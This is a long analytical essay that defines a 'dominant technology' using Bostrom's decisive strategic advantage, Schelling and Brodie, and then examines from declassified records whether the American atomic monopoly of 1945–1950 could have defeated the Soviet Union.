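# What would make a technology dominant, and why nuclear weapons did not qualify

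## What "dominant" means, and the conditions for it

A dominant technology is one that would give its first owner practically unlimited power over every rival. The atomic bomb is the natural test case because only the United States had it from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The United States dropped two bombs on Japanese cities in August 1945, but during its monopoly it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped the Soviet bomb project, and it did not rule the world. Whether it could have done so depends partly on what the bomb could do and partly on what Americans were willing to do with it, and the two are easy to confuse.

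On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly declared that there could be no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no single nation could have a monopoly of it. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a volume by five Yale University scholars, considered that declaration and found that it offered too little to reason from. A weapon that nobody can defend against looks like a means of ruling the world, but not if other countries can get it too.

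The later argument depends on the following dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, and the monopoly ends |
| October 1952 | Britain becomes the third nuclear power (France follows in 1960, China in 1964) |
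| November 1952 | The United States tests the first hydrogen device, in which a fission explosion ignites fusion fuel; it yields several hundred times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb |
| November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests a hydrogen bomb of comparable design |
| August 1957 | The Soviet Union flies the first intercontinental missile |
| November 1960 | The first American submarine with nuclear missiles goes on patrol |
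| July 1968 | States begin to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which enters into force in March 1970 |

### From "decisive strategic advantage" to a dominant technology

"Dominant technology" has no fixed definition in the literature. The nearest established term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Because the definition includes other advantages, whether a technology is decisive depends on its owner's army, economy, allies and enemies, and the same device might be decisive for one owner and useless to another. It also depends on the period. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not do so today. The entry also treats domination as much harder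 than destruction, because an agent that can wreck the world may still be open to attack, while dominating it may require being safe from any attack, present or future.

Such an advantage might lead to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton, and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, so a singleton need not be a tyranny. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. He suggests that an agency with a decisive technological lead could create a singleton by using its superiority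 to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depends.

Two later writers define the first of these terms more strictly, in different ways. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, requires effective countermeasures against all possible moves by opponents, a standard that no state in history has come near if it is read literally. He sets it so high because the difficulty of forecasting what rivals will do can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A modest edge in foresight or speed therefore adds very little safety, and an owner who wants to be sure needs a lead of several orders of magnitude. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires less in one respect, since the owner need not govern anyone as long as it can halt every rival's progress toward stronger technology while continuing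 its own. But pimpale also includes plausible political will in the definition. Whether willingness belongs there is disputed. This report treats it as a separate condition, which makes it possible to say that a weapon would have dominated with a different owner.

A dominant technology, then, is one that, added to what its first owner already has, gives that owner a decisive strategic advantage and the means to turn it into a singleton. This is much stronger than military superiority, which means only that a state would probably win its wars. A weaker enemy may still be able to do enough damage to deter the stronger state from attacking. A monopoly on a technology is not dominance either. Only the United States landed people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and this gave it no control over other states. Hegemony usually means leadership that other states accept partly because they benefit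 from it, and they can withdraw their consent if they are willing to bear the losses. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, the strongest navy in the world and the leadership of most industrial countries, but the Soviet Union still kept its armies in eastern Europe and went on building a reactor.

### Taking by force and hurting to obtain obedience

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes two kinds of power over a rival, brute force and the power to hurt. With enough brute force, a state can seize, expel, disarm or exterminate regardless of what the enemy wants. The power to hurt works only because the enemy wants to avoid being hurt. Burning a village, for example, gains the attacker nothing directly; it helps only if somebody then behaves differently to avoid more of the same. A state therefore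 has to use brute force to succeed with it, but the power to hurt works best when the state holds it in reserve.

An enemy's strength also affects the two differently. One army can cancel out another, but a side can inflict just as much pain when its enemy can inflict it too, though both become less willing to start.

Coercion, unlike brute force, works only if the victim understands what the threatener wants. He must expect to be punished if he refuses and to escape punishment if he complies. Schelling writes that certain death may stun a man, but "it gives him no choice". The two sides' interests must also allow some bargain, since an enemy who would lose everything by yielding has no reason to yield.

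Brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration. Schelling's example is the "come-along" hold in unarmed combat. A stronger man can knock a prisoner unconscious, but to make the prisoner walk to jail he has to threaten pain and offer relief. An owner who wanted to rule a conquered world, rather than empty it, would depend on threats every day.

Nuclear weapons added much more to a state's power to hurt than to its power to conquer. Schelling argues that mass extermination was possible without them. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and the United States could in time have killed its population by bombing, blockade and disease. Nuclear weapons made such killing faster and, more importantly, changed the order of events. An army once had to defeat the opposing army before it could reach the people behind it. A state with nuclear weapons can do monstrous harm to an enemy country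 without first winning, and winning no longer protects it from suffering the same harm. Writing when both superpowers had large arsenals, Schelling took it for granted that the United States could destroy much of Russia, but thought it virtually out of the question that it could conquer the territory and use its economy, except by threatening disaster to induce compliance.

He allows one exception. Two gunfighters can each kill the other, but only the slower one has to die. Similarly, if a surprise attack could eliminate the enemy's means of shooting back, the bomb would become an instrument of brute force.

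### Orwell and Brodie on the bomb of 1945

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the London weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, Orwell thought the most important question about the bomb was how hard it was to make. He proposed that, with some exceptions, an age tends toward despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to produce, and ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He thought tanks, battleships and bombers favoured the state, while muskets and rifles had helped the American and French revolutions succeed and let Boers and Moroccans fight for independence. Because the bomb seemed to require an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage, he expected two or three super-states to own it, tacitly agree never to use it on one another, and keep ruling everyone else.

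That forecast contains two claims about power. The bomb's owners would have nearly absolute power over people who could not retaliate, and they would be "unable to conquer one another". The second claim has held up much better. The Soviet Union had the bomb within four years, as Orwell expected, and no nuclear state has used one against another. He also thought that the bomb would make the outlook for subject peoples still more hopeless, but dozens of colonies became independent over the next thirty years. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and left Algeria in 1962. An expensive weapon may keep the number of owners small without giving any of them much power over people without one. Orwell says almost nothing about the years when there would be a single owner, because he assumed that they would be few.

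Bernard Brodie, the strategist who edited *The Absolute Weapon*, first argued that existing kinds of defence could not protect a city from atomic bombs. London's defence against the V-1 flying bomb had counted as a success. On its best day, 28 August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of 101 missiles, and only four reached the city. Had those four been atomic, the survivors would not have considered that a good record. Older defences worked by reducing an attack to a level the target could absorb, and Brodie saw no prospect of a city absorbing even one or two atomic bombs. Air superiority would not be enough either, because a weaker air force could usually get some aircraft through if it accepted heavy losses.

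He also calculated what an attack would cost. Suppose a country has 5,000 bombs, each costing a million dollars (the price the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer expected before long), and 500 hits would practically eliminate the enemy's industry. The country could waste nine bombs in ten and still win quickly for five billion dollars. Brodie and colleagues add that this holds only if the attacker can somehow prevent retaliation in kind.

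Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, his second chapter in the volume, answers that this is true only of an aggressor who need not fear retaliation. One who must fear it faces more destruction than any defeated nation has ever suffered, even if he wins. A good chance of retaliation, or merely the belief that there is one, is enough to create this fear. Brodie therefore concludes that armed forces, whose chief purpose had been to win wars, must from then on exist chiefly to avert them. The absence of a defence against the bomb had seemed to make world rule possible, but it works against the first owner as soon as there is a second.

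Brodie named monopoly as the first and most obvious case in which an aggressor would have little to fear. He thought the American monopoly was "bound to be short-lived". He worried more about a concealed monopoly, which would arise if states agreed to abolish the bomb and one of them cheated undetected. He considered this among the most disastrous situations imaginable.

### Six conditions

From these arguments one can draw up the conditions that a technology and its owner would have to meet.

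1. The technology disarms rivals or compels them, and does not merely destroy them. Destruction counts only so far as it removes the means of resistance or makes a threat that rivals have reason to obey.

2. No defence and no retaliation answers it. A rival who cannot stop the blow may still deter it by making the owner pay for it afterwards, and the payment need not be in kind. An army that overruns the owner's allies would do.

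3. Rivals cannot hide. The owner must be able to find their forces, and also their laboratories and factories, since a weapon that can destroy any target is of no use against one with an unknown address.

4. Rivals cannot infiltrate or catch up in time. Infiltration covers spying, theft, sabotage and smuggling. Brodie considered the possibility that agents might plant bombs in an enemy's cities and thought it practical mainly in ports, but even that limited route would let a state without bombers strike a state with many. "In time" refers to the lead, the interval between the first owner's possession of the capability and a rival's.

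5. The owner will use the technology, and rivals believe it. For an attack that disarms, willingness alone is enough, and disbelief on the other side may even help. A threat works only through belief.

6. The owner can keep enforcing. A defeated state can rearm, and an obedient one can cheat. Frederick Dunn, who wrote the introduction to *The Absolute Weapon*, observed that international inspection of the narcotics trade had caught a number of violators but had scarcely worked when a national government condoned the violation. An owner who meant to keep the whole world from building a rival technology would need something far better.

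The conditions overlap. Hidden forces matter because they can retaliate, and hidden laboratories matter because they can help a rival catch up. The conditions are still worth separating because the evidence on each is different. For example, whether bombers could have found Soviet airfields in 1948 has little to do with whether Soviet spies had already copied the bomb.

### Four thought experiments

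The ability to destroy everything is not enough to make a technology dominant, and for most purposes it is not even useful, because its owner needs a punishment that he can adjust to the offense. Suppose a button would kill every human being at once, including its owner. Nobody could defend against it or hide from it, and no one would survive to retaliate. But pressing it would gain the owner nothing, so it is useful only as a threat, and a rival who thinks that the owner wants to live will ignore the threat. An owner known to be indifferent to life might extort a good deal, but even he would have trouble governing. When a distant ministry hides a laboratory or underpays its tribute, he has to either end the world or let the offense pass, and after he has let two offenses pass, his threat is less credible.

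Dominance requires invulnerability and some means of reaching rivals. A perfect shield, one that stops every missile, aircraft and smuggled bomb, provides only the first. Rivals could still trade, arm and conquer their neighbours, and might in time build shields too. But if the shield's owner also has an ordinary nuclear arsenal, it can strike without fear of retaliation, and the shield makes it dominant. This is why the definition above refers to a technology added to what the owner already has. Rivals therefore have a reason to regard a defensive project as a threat, whatever its builders intend.

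In the third case, a pacifist state invents a machine that can switch off every weapon on Earth, instantly and without bloodshed, but refuses on principle to coerce anybody. No physical obstacle prevents it from ruling the world, yet its rivals carry on as before. They remain free only as long as the pacifists stay in office, stay pacifist and guard the machine well. A coup, an election or a theft could end that freedom overnight. Rivals who doubt the state's principles may well defer to it anyway, which gives it some of the effects of dominance even though it did not seek them. Brodie noticed a mild version of this in 1946, when he wrote that the United States was relying on its reputation for benignity, and on its evident weariness of war, to calm the powers that lacked the bomb. Domination requires a willing owner, but an owner's unwillingness does not make a technology harmless, or make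 it safe for others to treat it as harmless.

In the last case the owner has a weapon that meets every other condition, and everyone knows that a rival will have the same weapon in a month. A month is plenty if the weapon can find every laboratory and disarm the world in an afternoon. It is too short if the owner has to burn cities until a government gives in and then occupy a continent, because the rival needs only to stall, and any promise it makes under threat will lapse when the threat ends. The length of a lead therefore has to be judged against the time the owner needs to make the advantage last. Takahashi describes the same race in general terms, arguing that a temporary advantage, perhaps gained by luck, becomes permanent if its holder can make it decisive before the others catch up and restore the balance. A short lead also gives the owner a reason to act hastily and start a preventive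 war, which is a war begun now because the enemy will be stronger later.

Meeting all six conditions would probably be enough for a state to dominate its rivals. If it could disarm everyone safely, find everything, stay ahead, act on its will and go on acting, it would have no one left to fear abroad. But Schelling's point about collaboration would still apply, since the owner could prevent almost anything and still fail to obtain work that depends on enthusiasm or invention. The conditions also assume that the owner is united. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, remarked that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, any small group of the people involved would have found it hard to do the same. A country does not have a single will, and Bostrom's singleton must be able to put down threats from inside as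 well as outside.

### The Spanish conquests in America

Few historical cases even resemble dominance through technology. In the discussion that KatjaGrace ran, one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, arguing that a few hundred men with superior arms and no reinforcement from Europe had twice defeated millions of people. Others objected that the Spaniards had taken the rulers hostage, that local enemies of both empires had joined them in large numbers, and that European diseases had caused a large share of the deaths. Someone later replied that the local help does not count against the example, because getting local factions to fight for you is one way to take over a country.

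These are forum comments, and the historical record is more complicated than the proposal. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about five hundred men and received several hundred reinforcements in 1520 alone. In June of that year the Mexica drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses, so they could defeat a force that had steel, guns and horses. Smallpox then struck the city and killed the new emperor. When Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, most of the besiegers were indigenous allies, who numbered in the tens of thousands. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, at the end of a civil war that had split the empire and probably resulted from an epidemic. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

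The Spaniards may well have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because his definition includes "other advantages", and their allies and immunity to smallpox were very large ones. Their technology alone seems not to have been enough. They brought the same horses and steel against the Mapuche in southern Chile, who had no emperor to seize and soon took up riding themselves. After an uprising in 1598, the Mapuche pushed the Spaniards back beyond the Biobío River and kept their independence there for more than two centuries.

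## Whether the atomic bomb could have won a war between 1945 and 1950

Until August 1949 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to retaliate with, so it could survive an atomic attack only by stopping the bombers or by fighting on after the bombing. American officers studied both possibilities in secret, and most of their estimates are now public. A committee of all three services completed the most thorough estimate in May 1949 and concluded that bombing seventy Soviet cities would not make the Soviet government surrender.

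### The bombs requested and the bombs built

The first estimate of how many atomic bombs a war would take dates from September 1945, within weeks of Japan's surrender. Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent it to Major General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb. The estimate is in the National Archives' *Stockpile, Storage, and Military Characteristics* (1980), a microfilmed file of the project's correspondence.

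The air staff assumed that the United States must be able to cripple any other power at the start of a war, and took the Soviet Union as the hardest case. They listed 66 Soviet cities, which by their figures made 95 percent of the country's aircraft and 97 percent of its tanks, and chose 15 to destroy first. Most of the 15 would need three bombs each and the rest fewer, 39 in all. They added ten bombs for airfields that an enemy might seize within range of the United States and ten for choke points such as the Suez Canal, for a total of 59. Destroying all 66 cities would raise the total to 224.

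They then allowed for failures, assuming that 35 percent of the bombers would be lost and that 75 percent of the bombs dropped would fall close enough to the target. The assumed loss rate was worse than the 28 percent that the Eighth Air Force had suffered on its costliest early raid over Germany, in July 1943. About 48 percent of the bombs would therefore succeed (0.65 × 0.75), so the United States needed at least 123 bombs (59 ÷ 0.48) and ideally 466 (224 ÷ 0.48). Groves replied that the numbers were excessive, because Hiroshima no longer existed as a city even though the bomb had totally destroyed only part of it.

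The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the numbers that the country really had.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built in the year | Total yield (kilotons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4,190 |
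| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9,530 |

In 1982, the historian David Rosenberg published the U.S. stockpile figures up to 1948. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the later figures in 1993 (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). Before that, even specialists could be far off. In *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, Norris, Cochran and Arkin put the 1950 total at seven hundred weapons, more than twice the official number.

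The stockpile passed the air staff's minimum of 123 bombs only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. It passed the ideal figure of 466 in 1952.

### Assembling the bombs and reaching the targets

Bombs in the stockpile were kept as parts. The standard model was the Fat Man, the type that destroyed Nagasaki, which weighed more than 10,000 pounds. It had a small neutron source at its centre, surrounded by a sphere of plutonium, a layer of uranium, and 64 blocks of high explosive that squeezed the plutonium until it exploded. Abrahamson explains in *American Diplomacy* why nobody could store a Fat Man ready for use. The plutonium gave off enough heat to soften the explosive within hours. The batteries took a day to charge and needed recharging after three days, and the crew had to remove the bomb's casing to reach them. The neutron source lost half its strength about every four months, so somebody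 had to take the core apart periodically and test it.

Scientists had assembled the wartime bombs, and by 1946 many of them had gone home. In August of that year Norris Bradbury, the new director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told Groves that the country's most significant atomic weakness was that it had no organisation able to assemble a bomb at short notice. Some sixty young Army officers began learning the work in New Mexico. In November 1947 they flew the parts of six bombs and a portable workshop to an airfield in Utah, where they assembled the bombs. B-29 crews took them on mock raids and dropped one, without its plutonium, on a test range in California. For the first two years of its monopoly, then, the United States had never rehearsed an atomic attack from an unprepared base, the kind of base from which a war with the Soviet Union would have begun.

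Suitable aircraft were scarce too. Early in 1948 only about thirty B-29s, all in one bomb group in New Mexico, could carry the bomb.

Strategic Air Command's *Commanders Conference* (1950) is a secret briefing that the Air Force's long-range bomber command gave to senior generals in April 1950. By then half of its 512 bombers could carry atomic bombs, and it had six teams to assemble the bombs. But most of the bombers could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back, so the war plan began by moving seven bomb groups to eight British airfields. Three of these airfields had runways too short for a B-29, and only three had the essential equipment in place. A few machine guns protected the airfields from air attack. The B-36, a much bigger bomber, had the range to operate from North America, but a crew that landed one in Alaska when the temperature was below about minus 30 degrees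 would probably not get it started again.

Planners also lacked maps and other information about their targets. In 1945 the air staff worked from the Soviet census of 1939 and could not tell how far the cities wrecked by the Germans had recovered. Five years later the bomber command had usable target material for 60 of the 123 target areas in its plan, and would have had to photograph most of the rest after the war started. It wanted four reconnaissance wings for this and had roughly one. Soviet bombers and atomic plants would have been much harder to find than cities.

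The first attack would have come on the sixth day. As Strategic Air Command described it, 201 bombers from Britain would cross the Soviet border in two streams, one northeast of Leningrad and one over the Black Sea, while ten B-36s attacked from North America. They would bomb 32 target areas within about four hours. Each aircraft carrying an atomic bomb would fly with two to four others without one, to give the defenders more targets and more jamming to deal with. No fighter could escort the bombers that far, and the jamming equipment was about 35 percent effective.

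General Curtis LeMay reminded the conference that in December 1948 the force he commanded could have dropped about 20 atomic bombs by the ninth day of a war. In April 1950 it could drop about 70 by the sixth day. He also warned that without better air defence at the British bases, the United States might well lose the entire striking force on the ground.

### Whether Soviet defences could have stopped the bombers

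The Soviet air force fought mostly at low altitude in support of the army during the Second World War, and ended it with little radar and few night fighters. It was probably poor at stopping B-29s at 25,000 feet until the MiG-15, a jet fighter much faster than any American bomber, entered service in 1949. American officers disagreed about how strong the defences were. In a letter to the Air Force chief of staff, General George Kenney (1950) said he thought the figures he had seen for anti-aircraft strength in the Soviet Far East were much too high.

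The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which analysed such questions for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, examined the bombing plan in its Report No. 1, of February 1950. Its members flew with the bomber crews and, according to Strategic Air Command, reported favourably on accuracy. In practice runs against American cities, the average error of a crew bombing by radar on its first approach had fallen in a year from about 5,000 feet to 2,500, and the bomb destroyed buildings up to about 5,000 feet away. The crews did not face enemy fire in those runs. The group expected bomber losses and supply shortages to prevent the full campaign of atomic and conventional bombing that the war plan called for, but it thought the atomic part could go ahead alone.

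The closest test came in Korea. On 23 October 1951, MiG-15s attacked eight B-29s on a daylight raid and shot down three, despite the bombers' escort of American jets. That loss rate was close to the 35 percent the air staff had assumed in 1945. The Air Force then moved its B-29 raids to the night, when losses were far lower. An atomic attack on the Soviet Union would also have come mainly at night, but for much of the year the bombers would have had to cross Europe in daylight on the way to and from their targets.

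### How many bombs would have arrived

A simple formula combines these estimates:

bombs delivered = bombs available × share of aircraft arriving × share of bombs that work and hit

For 1948, with the air staff's values of 1945, the calculation gives 50 × 0.65 × 0.75, or about 24 bombs. The table repeats the calculation for other years and adds two cases with invented values to show how much the result depends on these values. The unfavourable case assumes that half of the aircraft arrive and 60 percent of their bombs work and hit, while the favourable case assumes 85 percent for both shares.

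| Year | Bombs available | Air staff's values (49%) | Unfavourable case (30%) | Favourable case (72%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 1948 | 50 | 24 | 15 | 36 |
| 1949 | 170 | 83 | 51 | 123 |
| 1950 | 299 | 146 | 90 | 216 |

The air staff wanted 39 hits on the 15 most important cities. The United States could not have managed that in 1947 or 1948 even in the favourable case, but in 1949 it could have in all three cases. If Groves was right that a city needed fewer bombs, 24 hits might have crippled most of the 15 cities in 1948. Some would still have escaped by chance. If the United States sent three bombs to each city, and each bomb had a 49 percent chance of exploding on target, all three would fail about 13 percent of the time, so two of the 15 cities would escape on average.

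The table is too generous in treating the whole stockpile as ready to use. LeMay's figures for the first days of a war are a better guide to a surprise attack. By the same arithmetic, his figure of 20 bombs in December 1948 gives about ten hits in nine days, and his figure of 70 in April 1950 gives about 34 hits in six days.

### What seventy ruined cities would have done to the Soviet war effort

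In October 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned atomic attack would achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), usually called the Harmon Report, gave the first systematic answer. Six officers, two from each service, wrote it under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The equal split matters because the Air Force and the Navy were then fighting over money for bombers and aircraft carriers, and each had a stake in the result.

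The war plan of the time, Trojan, called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. The committee had orders not to assess the chances of delivery, so it assumed that every bomb would reach its target. It noted that the Joint Chiefs would have to revise its estimates if fewer bombs got through. The estimates are therefore close to an upper limit for the first month of a war.

Harmon and colleagues expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The Soviet Union could repair the loss unless further attacks followed. Oil refining would suffer most, and high-grade aviation fuel would soon become critically short. Of the 28 million people living in the 70 cities, as many as 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be casualties.

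About ten times as many Soviet people died in the Second World War as the committee expected an atomic attack to kill. By the end of 1941 Germany had occupied land that held about two-fifths of the Soviet population and more than half of the country's coal and steel production, yet the Soviet Union won. The comparison is inexact because the Germans took months to do that damage, which gave the Soviet government time to move factories east, and American aid later made up some of the shortages. An atomic attack would have come much faster, and the United States would have been the enemy. Still, the earlier war makes it doubtful that the expected losses would have ended Soviet resistance.

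The committee thought that an atomic attack would not by itself bring surrender or critically weaken the Soviet government's hold on the people. For most Soviet citizens, it would confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers and increase their will to fight. A minority might come to hope for liberation, and the attack would cause a psychological crisis that the Allies could exploit if they moved quickly with armies and propaganda. Schelling's account of coercion requires people to expect that giving in will spare them, and Soviet citizens, with fresh memories of German occupation, had little reason to expect that.

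The committee also concluded that the attack would not seriously impair the Red Army's ability to advance rapidly into selected parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The army would weaken after that, as it ran short of fuel and used up its initial stocks of equipment. According to the intelligence estimate the committee used, the Soviet Union would need about 90 days to overrun western Europe, most of Italy, Scandinavia and much of the Middle East, though that estimate left out the effects of atomic bombing. The Red Army might therefore have reached the Channel coast before shortages began to weaken it.

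None of this led Harmon and colleagues to recommend against using the bomb. They called it the only way to quickly do serious damage to the Soviet capacity to make war, and thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending". They expected it to help the other Allied forces win with far fewer deaths. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed. They added that the damage to oil and other chosen industries would be well above the average, and that the findings about morale, though probably the best available, were informed opinion on something that could not be firmly evaluated.

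The finding about the Red Army remained in dispute. At the April 1950 conference General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, relayed an argument that others in Washington were making. They asked what good it would do to destroy Soviet industry if the Soviet Union had stockpiled enough supplies to reach the coast and perhaps take Britain. They argued that after six or seven months of occupation, western Europe would be lost for good.

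LeMay refused to believe that an army could overrun Europe while atomic bombs were falling on its homeland. When he served in Germany he had seen no great Soviet supply dumps, and another general put the stocks there at about ten days' worth. He thought bombs on the railway junctions at the frontier would leave the troops without ammunition. Vandenberg answered that behind the Soviet front in the last war he had watched men and women under guard pushing shells to the guns in baby carriages, through two feet of mud. A colleague who had toured the front in 1944 remembered that soldiers had felled trees to replace a broken bridge and moved on, but also that no enemy aircraft had been attacking them at the time.

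Neither side had much evidence. The Harmon committee conceded that it had limited reliable information on Soviet stockpiles but estimated that they were adequate for the first operations. LeMay's argument is strongest for a long campaign, because modern armies need fuel and shells. It is weaker for the first month or two, when the Red Army could have fought with the supplies it already had and the United States, before 1950, could have dropped only a few dozen bombs.

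### Whether the United States could have built faster

These figures describe a country that was not trying to conquer anyone, so someone who believes the bomb could have been decisive can reasonably argue that the figures reflect American choices as well as the limits of the technology.

Before the war ended, Groves expected the United States to build atomic bombs much faster than it did. On 30 July 1945 he told the Army's chief of staff that he would have three or four bombs in September, at least five in November and seven in December, with the rate rising further in 1946. At a steady seven a month the United States would have made 84 bombs in 1946, but it made only seven. In September 1945 the air staff noted that there was no approved production programme.

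The United States also demobilized quickly. Abrahamson reports that within five months of Japan's surrender the Army had shrunk from eight million to four million, and the Army Air Forces had given up half of their two hundred combat groups. While Congress debated who should control atomic energy and the United Nations discussed placing it under international control, Groves could not be sure of keeping even the bombs he had. In January 1946 he ordered work on better bombs and more efficient reactors without waiting for a policy.

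Some of the delay was involuntary. For a time, technical trouble seemed likely to force the partial closure of the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, which made all of the plutonium. Norris and colleagues describe shortages of the explosive castings and the neutron sources, and acceptable castings became available only in April 1947. The real increase came from better designs. A new type of core, which American scientists tested in the Pacific in the spring of 1948, produced 75 percent more energy from the same amount of nuclear material. The Mark IV, the first bomb designed for mass production, followed in March 1949. More money might have brought these improvements perhaps a year or two sooner, but scientists would still have had to make the discoveries and engineers to build the plants. Groves also made his forecast while the wartime project was running at full capacity, and he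 may have been too optimistic about the reactors.

The United States would have been in a much stronger position if it had kept its wartime effort going and had 100 bombs by the end of 1946. On the air staff's figures, about 49 of them would have reached their targets, more than the staff wanted for the 15 most important cities. The Soviet Union had few jet fighters at the time, and its cities had barely begun to recover from the war.

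A conqueror could also have struck again. The air staff did not estimate the needs of a long war, and the Harmon committee assessed only the first month. The plan provided for further atomic and conventional attacks after that, and the committee said that these could increase the industrial loss. At its 1949 production rate, the United States could have added about 60 effective bombs a year, nearly one for each of the 70 cities.

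Repeated attacks use up aircraft and crews as well as bombs. At a loss rate of 35 percent, the first strike in the 1950 plan would have lost about 70 of its 201 medium bombers while attacking 26 target areas. A crew would have had an 18 percent chance of surviving four missions at that rate. The air staff expected losses to fall once the bombers had won some control of the air, and destroying the Soviet supply of aviation fuel would have helped. But the campaign would also have depended on bases near the Soviet Union, some of which the Red Army might have captured.

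The case for conquest is weakest on ground forces. In the early summer of 1945 the British chiefs of staff considered, at Churchill's request, a war to push the Soviet Union out of Poland with the armies then in Germany. They expected a long struggle against heavy odds, without counting on atomic bombs. A few bombs a month would have improved those odds, perhaps greatly by 1947, but ground forces would still have had to fight the Red Army or wait for its supplies to run out.

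### The argument over a decisive advantage

In the online post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the artificial intelligence researcher Paul Christiano describes the American lead as an unusually short route to decisive strategic advantage. He suggests that nuclear weapons took about four years to make and another four to overtake conventional explosives by a wide margin. He thinks a four-year lead would have been decisive, but a two-year lead probably would not. He presents these as rough impressions and asks people who know the history to correct them.

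Christiano assumes that each atomic bomb cost $25 million to manufacture and killed about 100,000 people, or about $250 per death, compared with perhaps $10,000 per death for firebombing. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, roughly $2 billion, between the two bombs of 1945 gives about the same $10,000 per death. He estimates that by 1950, with development costs spread over more than a hundred bombs, atomic bombing was ten times cheaper than firebombing.

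The Harmon Report suggests that the tenfold saving is too optimistic. Its estimate of at most 2.7 million deaths in 70 cities works out to fewer than 40,000 per bomb, even if each city received only one. That reduces the saving to about fourfold, and losses on the way to the target would reduce it further. Atomic bombing was still becoming cheaper than firebombing. More importantly, we cannot infer from a lower cost per death whether the deaths would have ended the war. One commenter proposed measuring the time needed to destroy a target instead, since a single bomber could now do to a city what had once taken a campaign. That is a better measure of what was new, although the force of 1948, at 20 bombs in nine days, was still slow by it.

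The harshest critic in the discussion doubted that the United States could have dropped even one atomic bomb on the Soviet Union, because its bombers were slow and jets could catch them. The archives do not support this. If each of the 50 bombs of 1948 had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, the probability that all of them failed would be about half a percent. He also wrote that the United States had barely a dozen bombs in 1948. That was true in 1947, but by the middle of 1948 it had 50. He was right, at least for most of the period, that the arsenal was too small to do lasting damage to a large industrial economy.

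A defender of Christiano's view replied that the historical numbers reflect a decision not to exploit the bomb. A United States that had chosen conquest in 1945 would have kept its factories running and won control of the air first. The defender also argued that the United States only had to make the Soviet government surrender, not obliterate the country, and that a dozen working bombs on the capital and the main centres of production would have been enough. The production figures bear out the first argument, but the second conflicts with the only systematic study of the time. Harmon and colleagues did not expect surrender even after successful attacks on 70 cities, so a dozen bombs look far too few.

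The obvious precedent for the view that the bomb could have won a war is Japan, which surrendered after two atomic bombs. But by August 1945 Japan had lost its navy and most of its merchant ships, American firebombing had burned more than sixty of its cities, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. Japan also had no army in a position to overrun America's allies, whereas the Soviet Union in 1946 had the largest army in Europe, with troops already in the middle of Germany. The Joint Chiefs allowed that the committee's opinion on morale could have been wrong. Stalin or a frightened successor might have accepted terms after losing Moscow, but the bomb's owner would have had to stake a world war on that possibility.

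Others in the discussion raised objections that apply even to a larger arsenal. The Americans did not know where much of the Soviet atomic programme was, and in 1945 they did not know that they had only four years before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Another participant argued that a four-year lead in fighters, tanks or code-breaking would also have decided the Second World War, so the bomb was not special. This is probably right about a war between two fully mobilised enemies, and it weakens Christiano's claim that nuclear weapons needed a much shorter lead than any other technology.

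Christiano's claim holds up best as a statement about what was possible. With full wartime production, an army kept in being and a readiness to fight for years, the United States might well have defeated the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb, though nobody can estimate the losses with any confidence. The claim is wrong about the forces the United States actually had in every year up to 1948. In 1949 the stockpile was large enough to do very serious damage, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August. LeMay, who had reason to speak well of his own command, told the April 1950 conference that if war came that year or the next he could probably guarantee "ultimate victory" with acceptable losses. That would have meant winning a world war in which the Red Army might first have taken most of Europe.

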